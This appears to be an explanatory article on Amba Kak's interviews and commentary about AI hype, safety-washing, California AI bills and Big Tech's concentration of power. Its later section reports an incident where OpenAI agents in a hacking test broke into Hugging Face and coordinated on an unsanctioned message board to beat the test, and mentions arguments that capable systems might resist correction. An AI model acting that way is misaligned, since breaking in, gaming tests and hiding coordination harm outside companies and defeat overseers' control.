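# Amba Kak's interviews, podcasts and media commentary on AI power, 2023–2025

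## Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute and her media appearances

Amba Kak is a lawyer and technology policy researcher who, with Sarah Myers West, leads the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies behind it. She studied law in India and then at Oxford, where she was a Rhodes Scholar and also took a master's degree in the social science of the internet. According to her official AI Now biography, she advised India's telecommunications regulator on its net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favoring some traffic over the rest, and worked on global policy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Until 2022 she was a senior adviser on AI at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. She also sits on the board of the foundation behind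 the messaging app Signal, and she served on Zohran Mamdani's transition team after he was elected mayor of New York City.

Between 2023 and 2025, Kak presented the institute's arguments to people who don't read policy reports, through press interviews, podcasts, opinion articles and comments to reporters. She repeatedly argued that talk about what AI might one day do, whether hopeful or apocalyptic, distracts from the harm it does now, and that AI strengthens companies that already had too much power. Another recurring argument was that companies should have to show that their products are safe before selling them, since regulators and the public can rarely prove harm in time.

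In The Good Robot's *The EU AI Act Part 2*, a podcast episode from January 2024, Amba Kak said she had first looked at technology through the law and had mostly spent her recent years at AI Now "unlearning that". She had worked on what she called "the greatest hits of tech policy", including net neutrality, digital copyright and big data, and couldn't say when that had turned into work on AI. She thought that law usually reflects existing power and seldom disrupts it, but that the US had an unusual chance at that moment to use law to challenge the powerful. Her focus on power probably explains why she says little in public about how AI models work. TIME's *Amba Kak* (2024), a profile for the magazine's list of influential people in AI, quotes her as saying that technology policy is "about understanding power".

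### AI Now and its two reports

The AI Now Institute opened in 2017. When it wrote its 2018 report, facial recognition seemed to be spreading everywhere, but local protest then pushed officials in several cities to ban it. Since 2023, AI Now has cited that episode as evidence that no use of AI is inevitable. In 2021, several of its people went to the FTC to advise the chair's office, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during their last month there.

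On April 11, 2023, Kak and Myers West published their first big report after leaving, *2023 Landscape*, better known by its subtitle, *Confronting Tech Power*. Kak and Myers West (2023) argued that the core problem with AI is the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry. In their account, generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound after training on very large data sets) needs huge amounts of data and compute (the chips, data centers and cloud services used to train and run a model). Few companies have either at the necessary scale, so a start-up with a clever model still rents its servers from one of them and often hopes that one of them will buy it. Kak and Myers West add that the largest companies also have a political advantage, because officials in Washington who see AI as a race with China come to treat them as national assets that policy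 should boost and never restrain.

The 2023 report uses "Big Tech" to mean Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft. The term dates from around 2013 and has no fixed membership. In arguments about AI it mostly means Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, which is the best reading of it in Kak's interviews.

In the report, Kak and Myers West first recommended shifting the burden of proof onto companies, much as governments already do with food and medicine. They also urged regulators to handle privacy and competition together, because a company can present a measure as good for privacy while using it to weaken rivals. They advised advocates to pursue worker organizing and shareholder pressure as well as legislation. Many proposals at the time relied on outside experts to test AI systems for bias. Kak and Myers West objected that these audits leave the work of finding harm to people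 outside the company and crowd out stronger measures such as outright bans.

*Artificial Power*, which the AI Now Institute published in June 2025, repeats the 2023 thesis in angrier language. The institute argues that the list of leading AI companies had hardly changed in two years, and that established giants backed the best-known newcomers, with Microsoft behind OpenAI, and Amazon and Google behind Anthropic. It also argues that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us", in hiring, banking, criminal justice and immigration enforcement, where the people affected often can't see the system or contest its decisions.

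The other addition is the report's claim that the AI boom is a bubble. The report compares OpenAI's $5 billion loss with its $300 billion valuation, and Anthropic's $5.6 billion of spending with its $61.5 billion valuation. The Anthropic spending figure comes from the newsletter of Edward Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI business. The report also claims that no profitable use of AI exists or is "even on the horizon", which goes well beyond what those figures show. The claim about the horizon is a forecast that companies' later accounts can test.

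The report calls the AI industry both a bubble and a dangerous concentration of power. It acknowledges the tension between these claims and resolves it by looking at who would bear the losses. Cloud providers earn money from AI companies while the boom lasts, and they gain from data center construction even if AI disappoints, while taxpayers supply subsidies. A crash could therefore hurt investors and the public and still leave Big Tech ahead. This argument seems coherent, but it makes the claim about power harder to refute, since both a boom and a bust would support it.

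The two reports also have different audiences. In 2023 Kak and Myers West thought regulators were "primed for action". By 2025 the institute saw a much bleaker political situation, and its five-part program relies on people outside government. The institute calls for campaigns that tie AI to working people's economic interests, more union organizing, closer links between advocacy groups that now work on single issues, and a vision of innovation without AI at the center. The remaining part, a "zero trust" agenda of firm prohibitions and outside scrutiny, is the only one mainly about law. Under it, the industry would no longer evaluate itself.

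### From ChatGPT to Congress and the investment boom

Kak's media work follows the news closely. In spring 2023, when ChatGPT was in the news, Annie Lowrey of *The Atlantic* interviewed her about hype and government. That December, Kak published an opinion article on the ownership of AI in *MIT Technology Review* with Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, who had contributed to the 2023 report. The Nation's *Silicon Landlords* discusses the article. The Good Robot episode covered the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. In *20 Talks*, a series from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), she discussed AI in relation to data protection and competition law.

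In 2025, Kak became a regular source for reporters covering a Republican bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years. She also testified against the bill in the House. The AI Now Institute's press list shows her in seven outlets between May 15 and July 9, each time on state AI laws or the attempt to block them.

Kak's other subject that year was money. She and Myers West discussed *Artificial Power* on Computer Says Maybe, a technology politics podcast, and with Rebecca Bellan on TechCrunch's podcast, Equity. The AI Now Institute's *What's the real cost of chasing AGI* summarizes the topic of the Equity episode as AI companies' huge spending on shaky business models. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks.) Lightnews, a mirror of Kak's feed on the social network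 Bluesky, shows a similar comment to the business magazine *Inc.* and an invitation to a live show on how data centers affect the communities around them. Slush's *Amba Kak* (2025) lists her as a speaker at a start-up conference.

The table gives her main appearances. Dates from May to July 2025 are those on the institute's press list.

| Date | Outlet | Format | Co-speaker or coauthor | Subject |
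|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | *The Atlantic* | Interview | None | AI hype and the role of government |
| December 5, 2023 | *MIT Technology Review* | Opinion article | Myers West, Whittaker | Big Tech's ownership of AI |
| January 22, 2024 (recorded) | The Good Robot | Podcast | Myers West | The EU AI Act |
| September 5, 2024 | TIME | Profile | None | Her work and AI Now's |
| Undated | EDPS | Talk series | None | AI, data protection and competition law |
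| May 15, 2025 | *Financial Times* | Quotation | None | Momentum behind state AI laws |
| May 16, 2025 | CalMatters | Quotation | None | What the federal bill would do to California's privacy law |
| May 29, 2025 | The Intercept | Quotation and paraphrase | None | Whether state laws form an unworkable patchwork |
| June 17, 2025 | PolitiFact | Quotation | None | Rural broadband money and the federal bill |
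| 2025, after the June report | Computer Says Maybe | Podcast | Myers West | *Artificial Power* |
| 2025, after the June report | Equity | Podcast | Myers West | *Artificial Power* and the cost of pursuing AGI |
| July 1, 2025 | Hard Reset | Article with her comments | None | The federal bill shortly before its defeat |
| July 1, 2025 | Bloomberg | Quotation | None | The Senate's rejection of the ban on state regulation |
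| July 9, 2025 | *MIT Technology Review* | Quotation | None | The coalition for AI regulation |
| By September 2025 | *Inc.* | Quotation | None | AI companies as "too big to fail" |

### What each format can show

Kak's long interviews are better evidence of her views than short press quotations, because they give her room to explain and qualify them. Her answer on the EU AI Act, which runs for several minutes in the Good Robot transcript, is typical. She distinguished the public story about the law from its text, and both from how officials will apply it. She thought the story was already useful because it signalled to companies and the public that lawmakers could keep up with AI. But she worried that the text's exceptions for policing and migration might leave its prohibitions with little effect. A newspaper would not print the whole answer, and any single sentence from it would make her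 sound either pleased with the law or dismissive of it.

Kak also answers questions on podcasts that she hasn't prepared for. Asked without warning to name a good technology, she picked shared documents, then almost immediately remarked that they let her watch her colleagues type, which might feel invasive. This small remark suggests that she is suspicious of surveillance by habit, as well as when arguing in public. The hosts of the episode didn't challenge her much. Kerry McInerney told listeners that she works with both guests, and she is credited as a contributor to the 2023 report. Her co-host, Eleanor Drage, was "so happy" to hear Kak reject the idea that regulation always lags behind technology. Friendly questions bring out Kak's reasoning but don't show how it holds up against someone who disagrees.

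Reporters choose which of her words to quote, and some represent her argument more fully than others. CalMatters reported both parts of her view on California's privacy law: the federal bill could reasonably be read as leaving that law alone, but nobody could count on the courts to agree. The Intercept mostly paraphrased her argument, so the article shows little of her own wording. In an article on the competition for AI talent, which the AI Now Institute excerpts, she called the start-ups Inflection and Mistral "barnacles on the hull". She and Myers West had already used that image in the 2023 report, which also explained it in terms of rented servers and the hope of a buyout.

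Organizations that host Kak also choose which of her words to quote. The EDPS advertised its talk with a sentence in which she says that decisions about using AI depend "purely" on whether they will make a few companies more profitable. Taken alone, that rules out a hospital or school adopting a tool for its own reasons. It would be unwise to treat the sentence as her considered position without hearing what she said before and after it.

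### Whose words they are

Several people speak publicly for the AI Now Institute, so readers can easily credit Kak with things that someone else said. Hard Reset's article of July 1, 2025 features Kak, but the outlet's October 31 interview, on the concentration of power among AI companies, was with Myers West, according to the institute's press archive. Myers West was also the only guest on the podcast episode listed in Metacast's *The Triforce of Corporate Power in AI* (2023), an hour-long discussion of the report that she and Kak had just written. Hendrix (2025) brought together three guests for *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust*, a discussion of a possible crash, and Myers West was the one from AI Now. She also testified before Congress, in *AI and the American Dream* (Myers West, 2026), a year after Kak's appearance in the House.

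Kak and Myers West hold similar views, and their statements on concentration are nearly interchangeable. The AI Now Institute's *How Big Tech is co-opting the rising stars of artificial intelligence* reprints a press comment in which Myers West said that any developer working at scale depends on resources held by a few firms and that "there really isn't a path out of it". Their priorities sometimes differ. When the Good Robot hosts asked each for one policy wish for 2024, Myers West wanted quick action on competition, while Kak wanted bans on emotion recognition and on biometric systems in workplaces, policing and migration.

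Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, is easier to tell apart from Kak because she speaks mainly about military and nuclear uses of AI and the safety of AI systems. She also accounts for a large share of the coverage. One page of the press archive holds 18 entries dated from October 31, 2025 to March 6, 2026. Eight of the summaries name Khlaaf, four name Myers West and none name Kak. Kak still appears in the media, and the AI Now Institute's current *Press* page lists her discussing the public cost of the AI boom on the program Agents of Tech in October 2026. But attribution to "AI Now" is weak evidence that Kak herself made a statement.

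The archive is also limited because the AI Now Institute chooses what to include and which lines to excerpt, and it has little reason to advertise coverage in which Kak fares badly. Early versions give even less detail. A spring 2023 list on the institute's home page includes *MIT Technology Review* for April 18 with no indication of who spoke. The dates can also be misleading. The 2024 list puts seven items on November 15, including the TIME profile, which the magazine had published ten weeks earlier.

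## Her argument that hype and extinction talk divert attention from present harms

Kak made this argument most fully in spring 2023, in her interview with Annie Lowrey for *The Atlantic*. She began by saying that "AI" is a marketing term and that the systems sold under it don't think. Calling them intelligent, or too mysterious for anyone to understand, therefore helps the companies, because an intelligent product sounds valuable and an unknowable one sounds like something an ordinary regulator couldn't handle.

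She then turned to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. She argued that fear of it draws attention away from harms that people already suffer, while executives profess to care about safety but give little support to rules that a government could enforce. The AI Now Institute chose a line for its notice of the interview about how talk of futuristic risks hides the fact that "the thing that really scares these companies is regulation".

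Kak put the present risks into three groups: inaccurate output, security and privacy, and competition, given how much of the market Microsoft and Google control. None of these risks requires a machine that thinks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, which would not have affected models already on sale. In response, Kak called for immediate regulation.

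The steps in her argument depend on one another less than they seem to in the interview. A system can be unthinking and still dangerous, and an executive can be insincere about a risk that is real. So her claims about attention, executives' motives and what the systems can do each need their own evidence.

### Safety-washing

Safety-washing, a term modeled on greenwashing, means presenting a company as committed to safety to win trust or avoid binding rules. *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the idea with the oil company Chevron, which spends little on its two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. *Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how an AI company could do something similar, for instance by featuring its safety team in the press while giving it little power.

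In *The Atlantic*, Kak describes safety washing without using the term. She came closer to a direct accusation in November 2023 at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where companies had just agreed to outside testing of their models before release. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she called the agreement "fragile" until lawmakers put it into national rules, and asked why a developer would change a product in ways that hurt its profits. She also asked "safety for whom?" and what would happen to systems that were already public and doing harm. Three weeks later, AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applied the term to the same event.

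The Effective Altruism Forum post raises nearly the opposite worry from Kak's. Kak suspects companies of talking about extinction so that they can neglect problems like bias. The post uses the term "safety-washing" for companies that say "safety" but mean that their models are unbiased and polite, since that work may do nothing about extinction. A commenter pointed out that anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, while nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The commenter feared that the term would become a "bludgeon" against people with different priorities. That warning seems right to me for both the post's criticism and Kak's.

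Positions on particular bills are better evidence than anyone's choice of words.

Academics have since studied the same suspicion. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined how leading generative AI companies write about safety in public documents and concluded that the language helps consolidate the companies' legitimacy. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies also use technical safety measures, including alignment techniques and evaluations, to influence the law. Neither paper establishes what executives believe, since a company can also gain legitimacy from a sincere commitment.

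### AGI and job forecasts in 2025

By 2025, when Kak and Myers West appeared on Computer Says Maybe, their main target had shifted from talk of extinction to talk of AGI. Myers West criticized it directly, describing AGI as a grand narrative in which solving one technical problem makes it unnecessary to worry about climate change or cancer. Kak talked more about how such stories affect politics. She paraphrased a tweet by Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur close to the British government, as saying that AI wasn't everywhere yet because people still had to find more "AI-shaped holes" for it to fill.

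Policymakers had also been asking Kak and Myers West why anyone should worry about mass job losses if the products are worse than the companies claim. Kak answered that employers don't wait for results before laying people off, and that AI then serves as "a smoke screen". She wanted people to reject the idea that this future is inevitable, but to believe executives when they say they want it. As an example, she attributed a forecast about coders losing their jobs to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said that it might have been someone else.

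Kak was also wary of demands for more evidence. She said that officials and executives call AI too new to regulate, although researchers have spent a decade documenting what automated systems do to people. But she didn't want to sneer at anyone who enjoys ChatGPT. She preferred to ask whether unaccountable power is good for society rather than whether a particular product is any good.

This position is stronger than the one in *The Atlantic* because it doesn't depend on the systems being weak. Its main flaw is that it treats forecasts as statements of intent. An executive who predicts mass unemployment may want it, or may be right about where the technology is going.

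### Whether extinction talk crowds out other concerns

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of this argument. It reports three preregistered online survey experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the US and the rest in the UK. Participants either saw no headlines or read five, with short lead texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups differed mainly in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

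As one would expect, the existential headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't reliably lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, people's ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. In every group of the third study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

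One result did fit Kak's argument. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (adjusted *P* = 0.051). In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction.

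However, five headlines are limited exposure, and Kak's complaint was slightly different. She was concerned that people lose sight of regulation, and the people whose attention matters most for that are legislators, funders and editors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

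The evidence that extinction talk diverts attention from present harms is mixed. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* says that the Bletchley summit brought long-term risks to the forefront of the safety discussion, and Kak complained there that she was one of "woefully few" people from civil society in the room. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points to laws and orders from the same period that dealt with present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

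Swoboda and colleagues also break the distraction argument into four claims: that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy while they advocate self-regulation, keeps companies' public statements focused on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. They find little support for any of these. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and tobacco and energy executives had plenty of influence while playing down risks. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper isn't from a neutral party. He and his colleagues do concede that some tradeoffs are real, since cleaning bias out of training data, for instance, might do little about existential risk.

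### What companies did about SB 1047 and SB 53

California offers a good test of sincerity because it considered two bills on catastrophic risk in two years. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The original text required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that the models lacked hazardous capabilities (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mostly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

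| Organization | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then said that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Endorsed it before it passed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked for other agreements to count as compliance, then welcomed the signed law |
| Meta | Sent a letter of concern | Called the signed law "a positive step" |
| Trade groups | NetChoice asked for a veto | The Chamber of Progress and CCIA asked for a veto |

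Kak's charge fits OpenAI's conduct in 2024 quite well. In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely, praised the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House, and argued that binding rules should come from the federal government. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a company as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

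But industry opponents of SB 1047 were steering lawmakers toward present harms and away from catastrophic ones, the reverse of what Kak described in 2023. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms the bill targeted "theoretical" and cited research saying that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". OpenAI suggested that states could work on bias in hiring and on deepfakes instead. The people warning of catastrophe, including about 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies, wanted the binding law, as reported in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

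Anthropic is the hardest case to judge. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that AI could enable serious misuse within one to three years, and welcomed a legal duty to have a safety plan and be honest about it. But it had also lobbied to narrow the state's power to act before anything goes wrong ("pre-harm enforcement"). ControlAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, lists this in *Artificial Guarantees* as a contradiction between Amodei's words and his company's actions. So the accusation of insincerity doesn't come only from people who share Kak's priorities.

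Anthropic said in its defense that safety methods were changing too fast for detailed rules, but that such rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the field had better established practices. The two-year mark passed in August 2026, so its attitude to stricter laws from now on is a fair test of whether it meant this.

Industry became friendlier to SB 53 as the bill's obligations shrank. To answer opponents, lawmakers dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, writing that it would "formalize practices" that the company and many competitors already followed. It also argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure, which is a real reason to want even a modest law.

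The pattern suggests that companies prefer rules that place little burden on them. This is a weaker charge than hypocrisy, but it is close to what Kak predicted. Before SB 53 passed, she warned on Computer Says Maybe that some AI regulation is weak and mainly lends legitimacy to the industry. Companies will sometimes accept binding rules on present harms as well. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) backed a California bill on children's safety with companion chatbots, though it noted that the bill built on measures it already supported.

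### Her 2023 description and the systems of 2026

Of Kak's claims, the one that AI systems don't think has held up worst, at least as a guide to what they can do. In 2026, AI models proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. One can still deny that this is thinking, since the word has no agreed test, but a regulator can no longer learn much from that denial about what to expect from the product.

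Unreliability is a better complaint. On Computer Says Maybe, Myers West pointed out that language models generate false information, and objected to using them to advise doctors or fill in paperwork for nuclear systems. But it is risky to base a policy argument on the systems remaining unreliable.

Researchers who worry about loss of control don't assume that machines think in any deep sense either. As Swoboda and colleagues explain the argument, people find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a system, and almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and gains resources. A capable enough system might therefore resist correction whether or not it thinks in that sense. These researchers also reject the idea that people must choose between present and future risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both and about the connections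 between them.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there to work out how to get past the test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

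The break-in undoes the division between futuristic and present risks. In 2023, Kak could list security among present harms and leave loss of control to the people who talked about the singularity. Three years later, the break-in was both a loss of control and a security incident, and its victim was a real company. It was not a near miss with extinction, because the agents were trying to beat a test, which is far from trying to seize power.

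### What survives if the systems are powerful

If AI is as capable as its makers say, Kak's doubts about their motives matter more. A company that profits from a dangerous product has the same reasons to prefer rules that are cheap to follow as one that profits from a shoddy product, and its mistakes do more harm to other people. Her questions at Bletchley about whether outside testers have enough access, money and legal protection apply to the Hugging Face case. The three outside investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact what they published. They say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

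SB 53 also seems weak on incidents like that one. As the Assembly committee described the bill, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or a catastrophe with around 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A break-in that hurt nobody might be reportable only under a clause about models that deceive their developer. People who fear loss of control and people who share Kak's priorities could both want a wider definition.

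Her list of present harms is also still valid, because a more capable system can still invade privacy or give a wrong answer to someone who trusts it. But the suggestion that people who talk about extreme risks are mostly helping the companies avoid regulation doesn't hold up, because in California those people were often the ones asking for regulation.

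## Her argument that AI concentrates power in a few companies

Kak's argument about power concerns who owns what anyone needs to build and sell AI, so it doesn't depend on how well AI works. Kak, Myers West and Whittaker (2023) made the case in *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*, published in *MIT Technology Review* two weeks after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lost his job and got it back. Whittaker is a cofounder of AI Now and the president of Signal. They wrote that "there is no AI without Big Tech" as long as the industry keeps building larger and larger systems. If small, specialized models turned out to be good enough for most purposes, a start-up could train one without Big Tech's help, and much of the argument would no longer apply.

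### How a start-up comes to depend on a giant

The article builds on the 2023 report's point about scarce compute and data. Start-ups rent their compute from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and the big platforms have large amounts of data because they spent years tracking people for advertising. A start-up with a finished model also needs customers, and the same companies already reach most of them through their own products. Many start-ups never train a model themselves, but license one from a big tech company, or from a start-up that a big tech company has backed, and sell it under their own name.

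Investment deals add to the dependence. When Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023, Anthropic pledged to use Amazon's Trainium chips, so some of the money was likely to return to Amazon as sales. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* describes how such arrangements give a company control without ownership. A large tech company's venture fund gets early access to what a start-up knows and can steer its research, while free cloud credits push start-ups and academics to build on the large company's models. A competition regulator that looks only for takeovers would miss these arrangements.

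Start-ups keep paying for computing power after they train a model, because a chatbot such as ChatGPT uses it to answer every question. This is partly why the AI Now Institute considers cloud providers best placed to win.

The compute part of this account is much stronger than the rest. OpenAI needed Microsoft's data centers, but it built the leading model of 2023 without owning a search engine or social network. It didn't need a tech giant's customers either, since ChatGPT was becoming "the fastest-growing consumer application in history" that spring, according to TIME.

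Besides objecting to high prices, Kak and her coauthors argue that if many businesses build on the same few models, a single failure can hit all of them at once. They cite Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who had warned of this danger to the financial system.

### Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2023

Kak, Myers West and Whittaker took Sam Altman's firing and return at OpenAI in November 2023 as proof that "those with the money make the rules". OpenAI had given Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-4 and its other models in exchange for the use of Microsoft's computers. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, apparently without warning Microsoft. Microsoft backed him and promised jobs to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI. Within five days he was on his way back, and Microsoft then got a non-voting seat on the board.

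The episode supports the narrower claim that Microsoft couldn't stop the board from firing Altman but could make the decision very damaging to OpenAI. Most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, and the threat was credible because Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's models and enough computers for them to continue their work. Few other employers could have offered that. But a board about to lose nearly all its employees is in a weak position no matter who has offered them jobs, so the crisis doesn't show how much of the outcome was due to Microsoft.

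The three authors expected other start-ups to fall in line. OpenAI instead looked for more suppliers. Altman had already been seeking Saudi and Emirati money for a venture to rival Nvidia, which has a near monopoly on the best AI chips. On Hendrix's podcast for Tech Policy Press in November 2025, Myers West described OpenAI's newer deals with Oracle and Nvidia. Under the Nvidia deal, Nvidia pays OpenAI for each gigawatt of capacity that OpenAI brings online with chips bought from Nvidia. In June 2026, OpenAI presented its own chip, Jalapeño, built with Broadcom. TechCrunch described it as a hedge more than a clean break.

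OpenAI still depends on other companies' hardware, but it now uses several suppliers, so Microsoft probably has less leverage over it than in 2023.

### The same case for general readers and privacy regulators

Kak drops most of the detail about cloud contracts when she speaks to a wider audience. Her main point in the TIME profile of September 2024 was that she expected AI to strengthen Silicon Valley's leaders, while others saw a revolution that might unseat them. She recalled telling people that she understood the excitement, "but how about we talk about the less sexy business models". The profile also quotes her testimony to a Senate hearing on privacy that July, where she warned that without new rules, AI would carry forward the "extractive, invasive, and often predatory" data practices of the previous decade.

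That testimony helps explain why the EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, would want to hear about monopoly in its "20 Talks" series. In Kak's account, privacy and competition are hard to separate because a large stock of personal data is both a privacy problem and an advantage over rivals, and AI gives its owner a new reason to collect more. But the two aims can conflict. If a regulator made Google share its data with smaller companies to help them compete, more companies would hold people's personal information.

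### Public money and "too big to fail"

The 2023 article discussed governments only briefly. Kak and her co-authors described Microsoft's £2.5 billion investment in British cloud infrastructure, which the prime minister had welcomed, as a clear attempt to blunt an investigation by the UK's competition regulator. The investigation continued, and in July 2025 the regulator concluded that competition in the cloud market was not working well.

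By 2025, government support had become central to Kak's argument. She said on Computer Says Maybe that being too big to fail is "almost the outcome" of the industry's frenzied spending, "but it's also the point of it". In her account, the companies insist that only greater scale will improve AI, and this claim attracts private money and then public money. Eventually so much depends on the industry that no government wants it to collapse. She used the phrase "the house always wins" for the report's claim that Big Tech gains from either a boom or a bust.

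TechCrunch's notes for her July 2025 appearance on Equity call "too big to fail" a myth the institute wants to push back on. This is consistent with what she said on the other podcast. Kak thinks the spending makes a rescue more likely, but she rejects the conclusion that the public must pay for one.

She said much the same to reporters. In a comment reprinted by the AI Now Institute, she argued that President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which treats AI as a race against China, meant the government was "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what". She told the reporter for *Is the AI Bubble Too Big to Fail?* that the market was now locked into a future "where all roads lead to big tech". As evidence, the article, which the AI Now Institute excerpts, notes that Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Broadcom had produced 60 percent of the S&P 500's returns that year. Fortune (2026)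 reported in May that technology accounted for 85 percent of the index's return so far in 2026, by Goldman Sachs's count, and Nvidia alone for a fifth.

These figures show how many people's savings would suffer in a crash, which is relevant to whether a government would step in, but they are poor evidence of who controls AI. Two of the four companies in the 60 percent figure make chips, and the figure omits Microsoft and Google, which are central to Kak's account.

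In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief strengthened her argument by suggesting that the government might guarantee loans for data centers. Common Dreams reported a significant backlash, and OpenAI backed away within days. *The Wall Street Journal* then ran an opinion article, *You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business*. A Bluesky post shared by the AI Now Institute credits it to Kak and the post's author, probably Myers West. They argued that the suggestion was beside the point because a bailout had already begun. In the opening, which the AI Now Institute reprints, they say that regulatory changes and public funds will protect AI companies if private investors pull back.

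Kak's fullest written version of this argument came the following spring, in *The Great AI Grift* (Glickman, Kak and Myers West, 2026). The paper argues that AI companies are building far beyond any sign of demand, and that only the US government could back bets that large. The government favors it lists include a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centers, and another $1 billion for AI in Trump's 2025 budget law. The government has also brokered foreign sales for Nvidia and started a "Tech Corps" that sends technologists abroad to help other governments adopt American software.

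"Bailout" is the wrong word for most of this. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* defines a bailout as support that a government gives to prevent a collapse, but the measures it lists, such as export promotion and faster adoption of AI by government agencies, are ordinary ways to favor an industry. The biggest AI companies were nowhere near collapse. The known sums, including two federal items of $1 billion, are also small compared with the companies' own spending. On Hendrix's podcast, the economist Ryan Cummings estimated that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had spent $335 billion on capital investment in the past year. State and local tax breaks for data centers are harder to add up and may matter more. It would be fairer to say that the government subsidizes the industry and has given investors some reason to expect more help later.

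Cummings's view of a crash also complicates the comparison with the banks of 2008. He thought AI was more likely than not in a bubble, because the same four companies earned only $15 billion to $20 billion a year from AI products. But he expected less damage than in 2008, when falling house prices hit both most families' main asset and the banks' balance sheets. A company that builds data centers out of its own profits can lose a great deal on them and survive. Companies that have borrowed to build, such as Oracle, are more likely candidates for a rescue, although the giants would benefit indirectly if it kept their customers paying. Spending has grown since then. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a policy paper for which Kak gave comments, reports that the five largest cloud and data center companies expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026.

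Zitron, another critic of the industry, rejects the phrase in *AI Isn't Too Big To Fail* and calls such comparisons lazy when nobody backs them up with historical data. He is criticizing people who use the phrase to excuse the waste, which Kak doesn't do, but his demand for evidence applies to her as well.

In the 1980s, American chipmakers lobbied Washington for help against Japanese competition, and three successive administrations gave them subsidies, trade deals and exemptions from antitrust law. In 1986 the Reagan administration used the threat of sanctions to win US producers a 20 percent share of the Japanese market. Glickman and colleagues argue that this favorable treatment let Intel monopolize its field and stagnate, until the government took a 10 percent stake in 2025 to prop it up. This history is a fair warning about subsidies without conditions, but it doesn't support the claim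 that the house always wins, since decades of favors didn't stop Nvidia from overtaking Intel.

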